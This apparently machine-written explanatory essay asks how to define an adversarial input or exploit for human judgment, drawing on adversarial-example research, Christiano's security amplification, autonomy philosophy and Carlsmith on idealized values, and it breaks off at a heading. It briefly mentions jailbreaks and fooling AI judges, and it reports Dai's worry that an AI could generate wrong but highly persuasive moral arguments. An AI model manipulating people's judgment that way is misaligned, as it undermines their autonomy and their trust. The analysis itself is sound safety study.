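# Defining an adversarial input for human judgment when there is no external ground truth

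## Adversarial examples, and what changes when a person is the judge

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the usual illustration, in which adding a pattern too faint for a person to see changes a program's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon".

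People who work on AI safety have asked whether human judgment has similar weak points, meaning arguments, plans or stories that win a person's approval when they should not. These are harder to define than a program's mistakes about images. A photograph of a panda shows a panda whatever the program outputs, but when someone weighs an argument about how to live, there is often nothing to check the verdict against except that same person's judgment after more thought. In this report, the judge is the person whose verdict is at issue, and an exploit is an input that wins the judge's approval in a way that is illegitimate by some stated standard. It is still an open question which standard to use.

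### What the definition for classifiers relies on

Let f be a classifier, a program that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels. Let x be an image whose true label is y, and suppose that f gets it right, so f(x) = y. Now add a small change d, for instance one that shifts no pixel by more than some bound ε. The result is an adversarial example if

f(x + d) ≠ y, while the true label of x + d is still y.

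The second condition is needed because f is right to change its answer if d turns a cat into a dog. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) formalizes this condition by requiring that y remain the most probable label of the changed input under the distribution that produced the data. The paper includes a toy dataset in which a point shifted by ε is not an adversarial example because it fails this condition, even though the shift seems to defeat every possible classifier.

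The definition therefore depends on y, which usually comes from people. A textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), sets a "ground-truth classifier" beside the trained one and interprets it as how a human would classify the data. *MagNet* (2017), which proposes a defence against adversarial examples, equates the ground truth with the prevailing human judgment. The labels in real datasets also come from people. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how paid online workers labelled the best-known image collection. They saw candidate pictures and a definition of an object, with a link to Wikipedia, and said whether each picture contained the object.

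Each of those workers saw one proposed label in isolation and did not know what the other classes were. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that this made them likely to accept pictures of a similar but different thing. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) collects later checks, one of which found that roughly 20% of the images reviewed had more than one valid label. Another put the rate of plain label errors at 5.83%. The "true label" is therefore a human judgment, given in answer to a question that was framed in a particular way.

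Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the standard is correct behaviour, not agreement with people. Human labellers may be the best available approximation to that standard, but people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions too. Elsayed and colleagues, Goodfellow among them, add that if "adversarial" meant "departing from human output", it would be logically impossible to build an adversarial example for a human. Whether a large number is prime, for example, doesn't depend on human judgment, and a person asked in a hurry will often guess wrong.

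The researchers admit that the true class is harder to define for pictures, since an altered image is no longer a photograph of anything and its "real" class is a philosophical question. They assume that the label people gave the clean image still applies, because the change is small. In their experiment, thirty-eight people saw images for about 63 milliseconds each and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had computed the alterations against ten neural networks and kept them mild enough that a viewer with unlimited time would still see the original animal. The alterations changed the hurried viewers' answers. In one condition neither option was correct (an aeroplane altered towards "dog", for example), which let the researchers test whether an alteration steered the choice towards a class or only degraded the image. The hurried answer counts as a mistake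 because an unhurried viewer would not give it.

The definition loses little without the small change d. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) drops it and defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has built to cause a mistake. This suits arguments and plans, because there is no obvious way to measure a small distance between two essays. But the definition still needs the correct answer y, because a mistake is a departure from it. A puzzle in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) shows why y matters. When two nearly identical inputs receive different labels, we call the altered one adversarial, but the original is just as close to the altered input as the altered input is to the original. Without y, we know that at least one of the labels is wrong, but not which one.

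Researchers who attack language models already work mostly without a correct label y. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that success against an image classifier was easy to define, whereas a "jailbreak" (a text that gets a language model past its safeguards) succeeds if the output is "harmful", and harm has no formal definition. Researchers often have a second language model decide whether the output is harmful, but attackers may be able to fool that model too. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) were unsure whether a response counts as harmful as soon as the model engages with a dangerous request, or only if the information is accurate enough to use.

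### Three situations for a human judge

How much of the definition still applies to a human judge depends on the question being judged. It may have an answer that someone can check, have an answer that the judge can't check, or concern a plan or value with no agreed fact to judge it against.

People can judge some questions well without precise criteria. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, for which nobody can write down exactly what a good answer is. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy by this measure, and people do it very well. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, meaning that human judgment of the output is systematically flawed.

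**A checkable fact.** Here the classifier's definition carries over almost unchanged, and experimenters can measure misplaced trust. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 participants exam-style questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark with an answer key. With each question came an AI's chosen answer and a short explanation of it. Every participant saw forty questions. In ten the AI gave the correct answer, and in thirty it argued for a wrong one. A language model wrote the explanations in assigned styles, some with citations and statistics, some with proofs, some with flattery, and the researchers filtered out those that an automated rater found least trustworthy. Participants then rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7. For a question q and a style s, the "trust miscalibration gap" is

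ΔT(q, s) = (average trust given the adversarial explanation) − (average trust given the benign one).

A judge who could tell good explanations from bad would trust wrong answers much less than right ones, producing a large negative gap. On the trials in which people said they had relied on the explanation, about 65% of the total, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over all trials, people trusted wrong answers somewhat less, at 4.38 against 4.75 for right ones. Most of this difference came from people who drew on what they already knew, whose trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy questions, wrong answers earned less trust than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they earned more (4.72 against 4.52).

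The recruits only rated their trust and had little at stake, so we can't infer from their ratings what a doctor or a lawyer would do with the same explanations. People also made the answer key, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been right. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain errors, and finds errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. An error rate of 6 or 7% would shrink a real gap somewhat but could hardly hide a large one.

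Without an answer key, the ratings would still be 4.53 and 4.59, but they would show only that people found the two sets of explanations about equally convincing. They would not show that one set was an attack.

**A fact the judge cannot check.** Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues use it as an example of expert judgment that was wrong for decades, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced physicists to give the idea up. The definition applies to this case because the physicists' verdict differed from the truth all along, but nobody could apply it at the time. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with assessing whether a new AI system is safe to release, where the truth may come out only after the release has caused harm.

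**A plan or value with no agreed fact behind it.** People have no agreed answer to questions such as whether a person should care about strangers as much as about family. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell distinguish actions that people consider good from actions that are good in some objective and universal sense. Philosophers dispute whether the objective kind exists. Either way, Irving and Askell note, nobody can yet use it as a target for training an AI. Nobody can use it as an answer key for a study like Fan's either, so anyone who calls human judgment "systematically flawed" here must first say what it falls short of. Real plans usually combine questions of fact and value, as when a proposal for a new railway contains both predictions that will turn out true or false and priorities that no outcome can confirm.

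### Can a value system be wrong about itself?

In December 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, published a post called "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". Dai wrote that machine-learning systems go wrong on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike those they trained on, and that there seems to be no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help might do harm this way. While trying to find out what people most want, it could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values, and it could come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Deliberate attackers would also have an advantage, because a manipulator can easily check whether the target has adopted the new value, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and it is unclear how.

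A commenter questioned whether a value system can be misaligned with itself. An image classifier can be wrong because we can compare its output with our own judgment or with the truth. But for the purpose of aligning an AI, the person's value system seemed to the commenter to be the ground truth. Values may be inconsistent or change over time, but the commenter thought those seemed like different problems.

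Dai admitted to having no formal answer. Dai's intuition was that our values "make sense" only in a small region of the space of possibilities and behave more or less randomly outside it. It seemed wrong to treat the random part as what someone really values and then maximise it. The commenter replied that a person faced with two utterly alien situations might be indifferent between them. If a value system did rank them at random, the commenter asked, by what standard would the ranking be wrong, since it surely wouldn't be wrong by the value system's own?

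Dai then partly conceded the point. Perhaps our values apply to our mental models of situations, and we cannot model situations that are too alien. Adversarial examples might then affect how we build these models. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities work this way, by appealing to the part of the mind that estimates how much good our actions do. We might also use philosophical reasoning to distinguish less arbitrary values from more arbitrary ones. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain.

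The charity example is persuasive because there is a fact about how much good a charity does. The donor is wrong about a fact that a judge cannot easily check, so the example doesn't address the commenter's question about values. The cosmic ray example does bear on values, but it casts doubt on a value because of how the value arose, and many values that people are glad to have also arose by accident.

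Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has also written about "unreasonably compelling" arguments (ones that convince without giving good reason to be convinced), joined the same discussion. He accepted the basic claim but doubted that the analogy with machine learning added much to it, since the available remedies looked so different. Still, his wording was more useful than Dai's. He wrote that humans have inputs on which they behave badly "from the perspective of our endorsed ...". This offers a reply to the commenter. The claim is that a person's verdict now differs from that of an improved version of that person, whom the person accepts as the better judge. It doesn't require anyone to say that a value system is wrong by its own lights at the moment of judging.

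Another comment argued that either nobody can ever identify the inputs on which our values misfire, in which case there is no hope of solving the problem, or we can identify them, in which case our complete values were never fooled. The second half of this dilemma ignores when we identify them. Someone who sees through an argument a week after acting on it has identified the bad input but was still fooled by it.

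### Notation and five test cases

Write J(x, c) for the judge's verdict on an input x in circumstances c, where c covers such things as wording, order, available time and mood. Write R(x) for the judge's verdict on x after a stated process of reflection. Christiano's suggestion then looks much like the classifier's definition, with J in place of f and R in place of y: x is an exploit in circumstances c if

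J(x, c) = approve, but R(x) ≠ approve.

The flashed pictures fit this well. With 63 milliseconds to look, J may be "dog", and with unlimited time R is "cat". For harder questions, Irving and Askell describe a process in which the judge has access to all the world's knowledge, as long as it takes to think, and someone who points out the judge's biases in a way that helps to avoid them. Philosophers call the point where such a process settles reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell concede that it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for actual humans.

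R(x) is a weaker foundation than y for at least two reasons. First, a photograph's label does not depend on the classifier under test, whereas R(x) comes from the person whose judgment is in doubt, and anything that person reads or hears while reflecting could itself be an exploit. Second, R(x) depends on how the person reflects. A week of solitary thought and a week of argument with friends may lead to different verdicts on the same x, and the formula does not specify which to use.

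Five cases will serve to test this definition and its rivals.

- The trigger phrase is a short string of words after which the judge approves whatever comes next. The words give no reason to approve of anything.
- The flawed plan is a detailed and well-argued proposal that the judge approves. One of its steps contains an error that will make the plan fail, and the judge does not notice it.
- The unwelcome truth is a true claim with good evidence behind it, which the judge at first rejects. Anyone who wants the judge to accept it must overcome a resistance that feels to the judge like good sense.
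- The novel contains no falsehoods. Readers who start it as altruists finish it as egoists.
- The selected brief consists entirely of true statements. Its sender produced thousands of drafts and chose this one because it wins the judge's approval.

Almost everyone would agree that the trigger phrase is an exploit and the unwelcome truth is not, so a definition that misclassifies either is probably wrong. The flawed plan is less clear-cut because its author may have honestly missed the same error the judge did, so anyone defining the term must decide whether an innocent mistake can be an exploit. The novel and the selected brief are harder still because a fact-checker would pass both, so a reader who objects to either must object to something other than a false statement.

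## Would the person endorse it on reflection?

Comparing J(x, c) with R(x) shows whether a verdict changes on reflection, but people change their minds for many reasons, and most have nothing to do with trickery. The reflective endorsement definition therefore asks the judge about the way the approval came about. An input x is an exploit in circumstances c if

An input x is adversarial if J(x, c) = approve because of x, and the judge would think, if fully told how that approval arose, that x should not have persuaded them.

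"Because of x" excludes approval that the judge would have given anyway. A councillor who has wanted a new railway for years, and then reads a dishonest pamphlet in its favour, was not persuaded by the pamphlet. For the selected brief, "fully told" requires telling the judge about the thousands of discarded drafts. The judge may then decide that true statements are good reasons wherever they come from, or may start to wonder what the other drafts contained, and the definition allows either answer. Thinking that something "should not have persuaded them" is different from wishing that it hadn't. A patient may wish never to have seen a scan and still think it was a good reason to believe the diagnosis.

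Nobody can give a complete account of what went on in someone's head, so any practical test has to rely on a partial one.

### Christiano's three attacks

Christiano set out the idea in 2016, while working on the problem that a machine trained to imitate people will inherit the weak points in their judgment. He wanted a procedure that makes a judge harder to attack without anyone needing to know what the attacks are, and he called this security amplification. His candidate split a task among many copies of the judge, so that no copy saw the whole input. (He later added a note that this procedure can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.) He also imagined three attacks on the procedure.

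One was a hypothetical trigger phrase, "not playing solitaire", that makes the judge fail on reading it or even thinking of it. If the procedure breaks the input into single words, no copy of the judge reads the whole phrase. The copies can also vary their own wording at random, so that an attacker can't easily steer them into producing it. Christiano conceded that these measures do nothing against a phrase as common as "one more".

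The definition classifies the trigger phrase correctly, because a judge who learns that three particular words caused the approval will say that the words should not have affected the decision. But the explanation must describe the words without quoting them, since reading them would trigger the judge's approval again, probably of the explanation as well.

The next attack was the unreasonably compelling argument. Hearing arguments from people may usually make the judge's beliefs more accurate. But if the arguments come from something much cleverer than any person, in the extreme case there might be an unreasonably compelling one for almost any position. Splitting the text into words doesn't help, because somebody must eventually evaluate the argument. So Christiano split up the evaluation. The judge asks whether a conclusion follows from two premises, records the answer, and later reviews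 the list of answers without going back to the full text.

Christiano explained what makes such an argument unreasonable by asking what follows if you can predict its effect on you. Suppose you learn that you will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly, knowing where it came from, and then believe X. You can believe X now, without waiting for the argument, because a correct evaluation will lead you to it.

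This does not work without the word "correctly". If you learn only that you will hear a speech on Tuesday and believe X by Wednesday, you have learned that the speech is persuasive, but not much about whether X is true. It therefore matters what counts as a correct evaluation, and Christiano relied on the judge's own opinion to decide that. An evaluation seems incorrect if the judge, fully understanding how it went, would not think that the argument should have persuaded them.

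The last attack was an appeal to a broken intuition. People make some judgments without steps they could list. They ask themselves a question and an answer comes. Christiano's example was a thought experiment about simulations and torture, which upsets someone so much that they answer irrationally. The judge can try the question again with the details changed, look for reasons to distrust the reaction, and treat it as one piece of evidence among several. If the reaction passes all of these checks, Christiano wrote, it is not clear on what grounds we are calling it a vulnerability.

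I think that is too quick, and the definition has little to offer here.

The full explanation of how the approval arose may be only that the question came up and the answer seemed obvious. A judge given that explanation can do little except consult the same intuition again.

### An argument that survives every review

Suppose the judge finds an argument convincing, reviews the steps of the evaluation, and is still convinced. Christiano saw two places where an error could remain. A single step might contain a small trick of its own, in which case the judge can break that step down further. Or the judge might be wrong about whether the steps together should convince anyone, and this second kind of error can repeat itself. Let x₀ be the argument, x₁ a summary of how the judge evaluated it, x₂ a summary of how the judge evaluated x₁, and so on. The troublesome argument is one for which

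J(xₙ, c) = approve, for every n = 0, 1, 2, …

Christiano called an argument that the judge endorses at every level a kind of fixed point. If an attacker can find one, further rounds of review give no protection against it. But he wasn't sure what to make of such arguments. A plainly wrong argument could conceivably be endorsed this way, but he found it very hard to construct a plausible example. An argument endorsed at every level seemed to him to convince for reasons the judge endorses, so he doubted that it should be called "unreasonably" convincing.

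Under the definition, x is not an exploit if the judge never concludes that x should not have persuaded them. This may not be a good result, because examples seem easier to find than Christiano suggested. Suppose a gambler sees red come up six times in a row and concludes that black is due. On review, the gambler finds a true premise (red and black come up equally often in the long run), an accurate observation, and an inference that looks fine because the gambler believes the rule behind it. Reviewing the review means applying the same rule again. Christiano could reply that the gambler would find the mistake by considering smaller questions, such as whether one spin can affect the next. That would often work, but only because the gambler has some other belief that conflicts with the rule. A judge who has no such belief will approve the inference at every review.

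Surviving repeated review is stronger evidence for an argument when the reviews are more independent. Suppose a bad argument has an even chance of getting past any one review. If ten reviews are independent, it gets past all of them with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so surviving them is strong evidence for an argument. If all ten share one blind spot, the probability is still one half. Successive reviews by the same person are probably closer to the second case. Christiano similarly pointed out that showing a clever argument to ten copies of himself instead of one just produces ten convinced copies.

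The forum post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* raises the same worry about reflective equilibrium. People who revise their moral views until they are consistent stop when they no longer feel any urge to change them. Their views determine when they stop, and a mistake in the initial setup can lead them to settle on the wrong views.

On questions of fact, an argument can pass every review and still be wrong, as the case for the aether was. Christiano may be right that "unreasonable" is the wrong word for such an argument, but the judge has still accepted a false conclusion. Christiano's doubt is more convincing when the argument is about what to care about. If a judge endorses such an argument at every level of review, anyone who still calls it an exploit has to appeal to something other than that judge's opinion.

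### The conclusion and the route to it

A judge looking back on an approval can ask whether the conclusion still seems right and whether the input should have persuaded them, and the answers can differ.

| | "It should have persuaded me" | "It should not have persuaded me" |
|---|---|---|
| **"I still accept the conclusion"** | A sound proof, which the judge has checked again | A trick that leads to a truth: a friend invents a neighbour's death to get the judge's boiler inspected, and the boiler really is leaking |
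| **"I no longer accept the conclusion"** | Honest evidence that misleads: a reliable medical test gives one of its rare false positives | The trigger phrase |

Simply comparing J(x, c) with R(x) flags the cases in the bottom row as exploits. This wrongly includes the honest medical test and misses the friend's invented story. Reflective endorsement flags the right-hand column instead. The owner still believes the boiler was dangerous, but now because an engineer measured the leak. The friend's story was never a reason to believe it, even if the owner forgives the lie.

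The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as the use of honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs", and notes that researchers disagree about where manipulation begins. Whether the person endorses a belief only determines which row of the table a case belongs in. The boiler's owner endorses the belief wholeheartedly, so the friend's story is ruled out only by the requirement of honesty.

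An invented example shows how much the difference matters. A committee approves 80 plans at first reading, then withdraws approval from 20 of them (25%) after a review. We can't tell from this how many of the 80 were exploits. There might be none, if all 20 withdrawals were due to a later rise in the price of steel and nothing was wrong with the other 60 approvals. Or all 80 might be exploits, if every plan won approval through a misleading summary and 60 happened to be good anyway. Now suppose the committee learns how each approval arose and also answers the second question.

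| | Should have persuaded us | Should not have persuaded us | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still approved | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Withdrawn | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Ten plans met the definition of an exploit. Counting withdrawals would have identified only six of them and wrongly included 14 plans that the committee had good reason to approve.

Even the six are a mixture. Perhaps five contain honest arithmetic slips that the committee missed, while in the sixth the author deliberately buried a cost overrun in an appendix. The members say that none of the six plans should have persuaded them, so the definition counts all six as exploits. It treats the flawed plan the same way, since an innocent mistake can be an exploit if the judge thinks they should have caught it. A more lenient judge, who thinks no reasonable reader would have noticed the error, would put the same plan in the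 left-hand column. To separate the buried overrun from the arithmetic slips, we need to know something besides the committee's regrets, such as what each author did, or how often plans that nobody had tailored to the committee fail the same review.

### Endorsement in the philosophy of autonomy

The definition resembles older ideas in philosophical work on autonomy, about when people's desires and values are really their own. Frankfurt (2005) starts from people's ability to observe their own minds, as if from a distance, and to approve or disapprove of what they find. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, explains the theory of free will that Frankfurt built on this ability in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as order coffee. A second-order desire is about other desires, such as wanting one's desire for coffee to win out over one's desire for tea. People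 act freely, roughly, when the desire that moves them is the one they want to move them. Notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College give the contrasting case of the unwilling addict, whose will is not free because it is not the will the addict wants to have.

Frankfurt's conditions concern a person's state of mind at the time of acting, regardless of how it arose. His theory therefore tests whether people endorse a desire, much as the rows of the table test whether they endorse a conclusion. Gerald Dworkin paid more attention to how the state of mind arises. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he holds that people are autonomous only if they identify with the influences that motivate them and the process of identification meets procedural constraints. Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999) quotes a later statement of these constraints, "procedural independence", which excludes influences that make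 the identification alien to the person. Vice argues that someone can satisfy all of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous.

The closest proposal to the reflective endorsement definition is Robert Young's from 1980, which Christman (1991) discusses in a note in *Autonomy and Personal History*. On Young's view, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they still identify with it after becoming aware of the processes that produced it. This condition needs little change to apply to verdicts instead of desires.

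Christman's own account drops identification and looks at how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out its conditions. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if

- they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it;
- this lack of resistance was not the work of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
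- the reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman mostly had preferences in mind and left open whether the model applies to beliefs. It doesn't automatically extend to them, because a belief about what a railway will cost needs evidence in a way that a taste for jazz does not. A person can also be untroubled by how they came to hold a belief that is false.

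Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants their choices to come about that way. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove a craving is a plausible real case. The same hypnosis would be an exploit if a tobacco company used it on someone who had never agreed to it. The reflective endorsement definition can treat the two cases differently because it depends on whether each person would endorse the process on reflection.

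The best-known difficulty for these theories is a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that if a desire is mine only because I endorse it at a second level, then something must show that the second-level judgment is mine too, and so on. Frankfurt tried to end the regress with a "decisive commitment" to one desire. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Gary Watson called this arbitrary, and Frankfurt later admitted that the notion was "terribly obscure". Christiano's fixed point is less arbitrary, because the judge approves at every level of review. But it doesn't answer a second objection reported in the encyclopedia entry, that manipulation or oppression may have tainted people's reflective judgments just as much as their everyday ones.

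### When the manipulator supplies the endorsement too

In Mele's best-known example of this, which Cyr retells, Beth was petty and somewhat cruel at school and worked for years to become kind. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals, sometimes felt guilty about it, and worked just as deliberately to get rid of the guilt. One night a team of psychologists erases Beth's values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, so she reflects on it, finds that it fits her values perfectly, decides that she has finally seen through morality, and kills him. She meets Frankfurt's conditions for acting freely, but many people find it hard to believe that she acted freely.

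The horror of the murder may affect that reaction. Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, uses a milder case in which a dean wants a philosopher, also called Beth, to work harder, and has neuroscientists give her the values of an industrious colleague. Beth and her colleague both fully support their way of life on critical reflection. Matheson finds that this Beth, too, seems not to be responsible for her first actions after the change, even though she only works harder.

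The reflective endorsement definition requires that someone tell each Beth about the procedure, which nobody has done. Once told, she might be appalled. But, as Christman objects to Young, conditioning could be so strong that people still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. The murderous Beth might say that the psychologists did her a favour. Requiring her values to form a coherent whole over many years doesn't help either, since, as Christman points out, manipulators could shape an entire life coherently.

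Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody controls the character they start with, so if an outside origin were enough to disqualify a person's values, nobody could act freely. He draws on a story by Greg Egan in which a man with brain damage receives a neural network built from the records of four thousand dead men. The man adjusts his tastes, falls in love, and worries that the choice wasn't really his, but comes to think that everyone has to make a life out of influences they did not choose.

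A critic could answer that Beth's case is special because other people secretly controlled her. Matheson finds this condition ad hoc and argues that a person can seem no more responsible when the controlling force has no intentions.

Cyr's argument about freedom is good, but it is less useful for defining an exploit. We can hold Beth responsible for the murder and still refuse to accept her approval as evidence that the operation was legitimate, because the operation produced the approval. This problem doesn't arise when people use values they absorbed in childhood to review an argument they heard last week, because the argument didn't produce those values.

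For the same reason, the objection is less serious for most everyday influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes "global" manipulation, which reprograms most of a person's mind, from ordinary tactics such as guilt trips and nagging, and notes that few philosophers have explored how the two are related. A guilt trip leaves most of its target's beliefs and values in place, and the target can use them to recognize the manipulation later. But the entry also counts gaslighting as an ordinary tactic, and gaslighting undermines the ability that the definition depends on by making people doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's.

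The novel does something similar more slowly. Readers who have become egoists by the end will judge it by egoist values, and may well say that it opened their eyes. Beth's operation probably fails Christman's historical condition, because she would have resisted it had she been awake and known what was happening. The novel may pass, because a reader who has changed a little by chapter ten may see nothing to resist in chapter eleven.

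One possible repair is to require that the judge's reasons be objectively good. Christman rejects such a requirement for autonomy because it cuts the concept off from the decisions that real people make. For judgments of value, it would also need the external ground truth that we lack. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that undemanding tests of rational self-appraisal face fatal counterexamples, that demanding ones exclude people who seem autonomous, and that no procedure of rational reflection will confer autonomy.

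Another repair is to ask the judge beforehand, as in Christiano's prediction. If Beth is told about the operation the day before, including what she will believe when she wakes up, she will say that it should not persuade her of anything. An altruist about to open the novel might say the same. But the judge who is about to hear the unwelcome truth might say it too, since they could object in advance to anything that would overcome their resistance, including good evidence.

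## Which kind of reflection counts

Asking Beth about the operation the day before and asking her the day after are both ways of finding out what she thinks on reflection, and she gives opposite answers. R(x) has no definite value until someone names an idealization procedure, meaning the specified improvement of the judge whose verdict serves as the standard. Write R(x, P) for the verdict that procedure P leads to. The formula from the first section becomes

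J(x, c) = approve, but R(x, P) ≠ approve,

and whether x is an exploit can now depend on P. So can the judge's answer to whether x should have persuaded them.

Two cases from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) show how much can depend on the kind of reflection used. Denny has $10,000 and is inclined to buy a grand piano, although giving the money to a malaria charity would save several lives. He would give it away if he imagined those lives more vividly. Ernesto is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't face it, but he would want to do it if he could step back and think dispassionately. A procedure that makes everything more vivid would help Denny and probably make things worse for Ernesto. Most people would choose vividness for Denny and calm for Ernesto, but they can do so only because they already have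 a view about what each man should do.

### What could single out a procedure?

Carlsmith examines idealizing subjectivism, the theory that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. The argument against relying on the theory has three premises.

- People have no fixed set of final goals that a procedure could leave untouched. An imaginary robot might have its goal, making paperclips, written in a slot in its program, and we could make the robot cleverer while checking that the slot stayed the same. Human values are too tangled for that.
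- There is no independent truth about value for the procedure to track. If there were, we could simply choose the procedure that tracked it best.
- Some procedures are plainly bad. Brainwashing could turn almost anyone into a person who wants to eat bricks.

Something must therefore distinguish good procedures from bad ones. Carlsmith considers three candidates: facts independent of the person's attitudes, the person's current attitudes, and the attitudes an idealized version of the person would have.

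The most promising procedure that ignores the person's attitudes is to supply full information. This corrects ordinary mistakes, like that of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unfeeling robot. Carlsmith also sees some force in the thought that the world can give no further help to a person who knows everything. But that person's values may still conflict. Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no important difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and he could have full information without learning which one.

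We could settle such conflicts with a rule, for instance that simple principles outweigh scattered intuitions. Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that we borrow whatever rules have worked in subjects with checkable answers, such as physics. But if simple theories succeed in physics because the physical world is often simple, their success is no reason to prefer them where, by the second premise, there is nothing to get right.

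Full information may also turn a person into someone their original self would not recognise. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrors bouncing light around in a computation that he can't explain to the present Carlsmith. The larger Carlsmith says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The present Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which the larger one calls a dreadful mistake. On the full-information view, the larger Carlsmith is right by definition. By the same reasoning, a dog's owner should defer to an all-knowing descendant of the dog's mind about whether to put the dog down, but few owners would feel bound to do so.

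If we use the person's present attitudes to choose the procedure instead, the result at least has some claim to be theirs. But people disagree with themselves about how to reflect, and Carlsmith suspects that their answer may vary with the weather or with breakfast. It is also unclear why views about how to reflect should override all their other views. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. We may hope the wish overrides the desire, but she has both now, and being about another desire doesn't obviously give the wish more weight.

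A worse problem is that a person's present attitudes about reflection could not be mistaken, because they would set the standard for everything else. A sect member who is willing to reflect only in the company of the sect's elders would be reflecting correctly. People normally treat their methods as open to correction. For example, someone who discovers that a favourite method of moral reasoning would lead them to stop loving their children is likely to drop the method.

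It is circular to reply that the sect member would choose a better procedure if better informed, because we need a procedure to say what "better informed" involves, and a procedure is what we were trying to choose. We could try to break the circle by accepting any procedure P that a person would approve of after going through it, so that R(P, P) = approve, but this condition is far too easy to satisfy. If B is a month with a skilled brainwasher, the victim ends the month grateful for it and convinced that they have learned the truth, so R(B, B) = approve. Christiano had trouble imagining a bad argument that its judge would endorse at every level of review, but it is much easier to imagine a bad method of review that people would endorse after using it.

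The other way to avoid the circularity is to keep adding checks. Suppose ten copies of a person think about a question for a thousand years, and ten more copies approve each step. Carlsmith finds there is always a reason to want a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking.

The argument is strong against anyone who wants R(x, P) to determine what is valuable, but calling an input an exploit requires less. Carlsmith allows that a person can reasonably defer to a process that is merely better than their present judgment. For example, a committee that approved a plan at midnight after ten hours of meetings can trust the verdict it reaches the next morning without having found the perfect procedure. The argument also assumes there is no independent truth, so it doesn't apply to questions like what a railway will cost, where we can prefer the procedures that have made accurate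 forecasts. It is still a problem for questions of value where several procedures look better than J but disagree with one another.

### Two readers of the same two books

The order in which people learn things can produce such a disagreement. Suppose two friends want to decide whether strangers should matter to them as much as family. Book A argues that they should, and book B argues that they should not. Each friend starts with a score of 0 and accepts equal concern if the final score is above 0. Book A adds 2 and book B subtracts 2, but a book that goes against the reader's current view has only a quarter of that effect, because the reader finds its arguments weak.

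| | After the first book | After the second | After rereading both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B, then A | −2 | −1.5 | −3 |

Each further reading of the pair moves each friend another 1.5 points in the direction they were already going. The friends have the same information but reach stable, opposite verdicts. Discussion would only add another procedure, whose outcome may depend on who speaks first.

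Learning doesn't have to work like this. A person who updates beliefs by the rules of probability multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor for the strength of each piece of evidence:

final odds = starting odds × strength of A × strength of B.

If A multiplies even odds by 4 and B halves them, the result is 2 to 1 in either order. So on a question of fact, a reader who discounts B only because they read A first has made a mistake. This is harder to say about a question of value, because finding the case for favouritism unconvincing is part of having come to care about strangers equally.

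Carlsmith thinks much of real life is like this. For example, someone might fall for a person who loves the Stoics and end up living in another state and reading Seneca. Experiments have found that order can change quick judgments too, but here no amount of thinking time removes the difference.

### Why should the improved verdict count for more?

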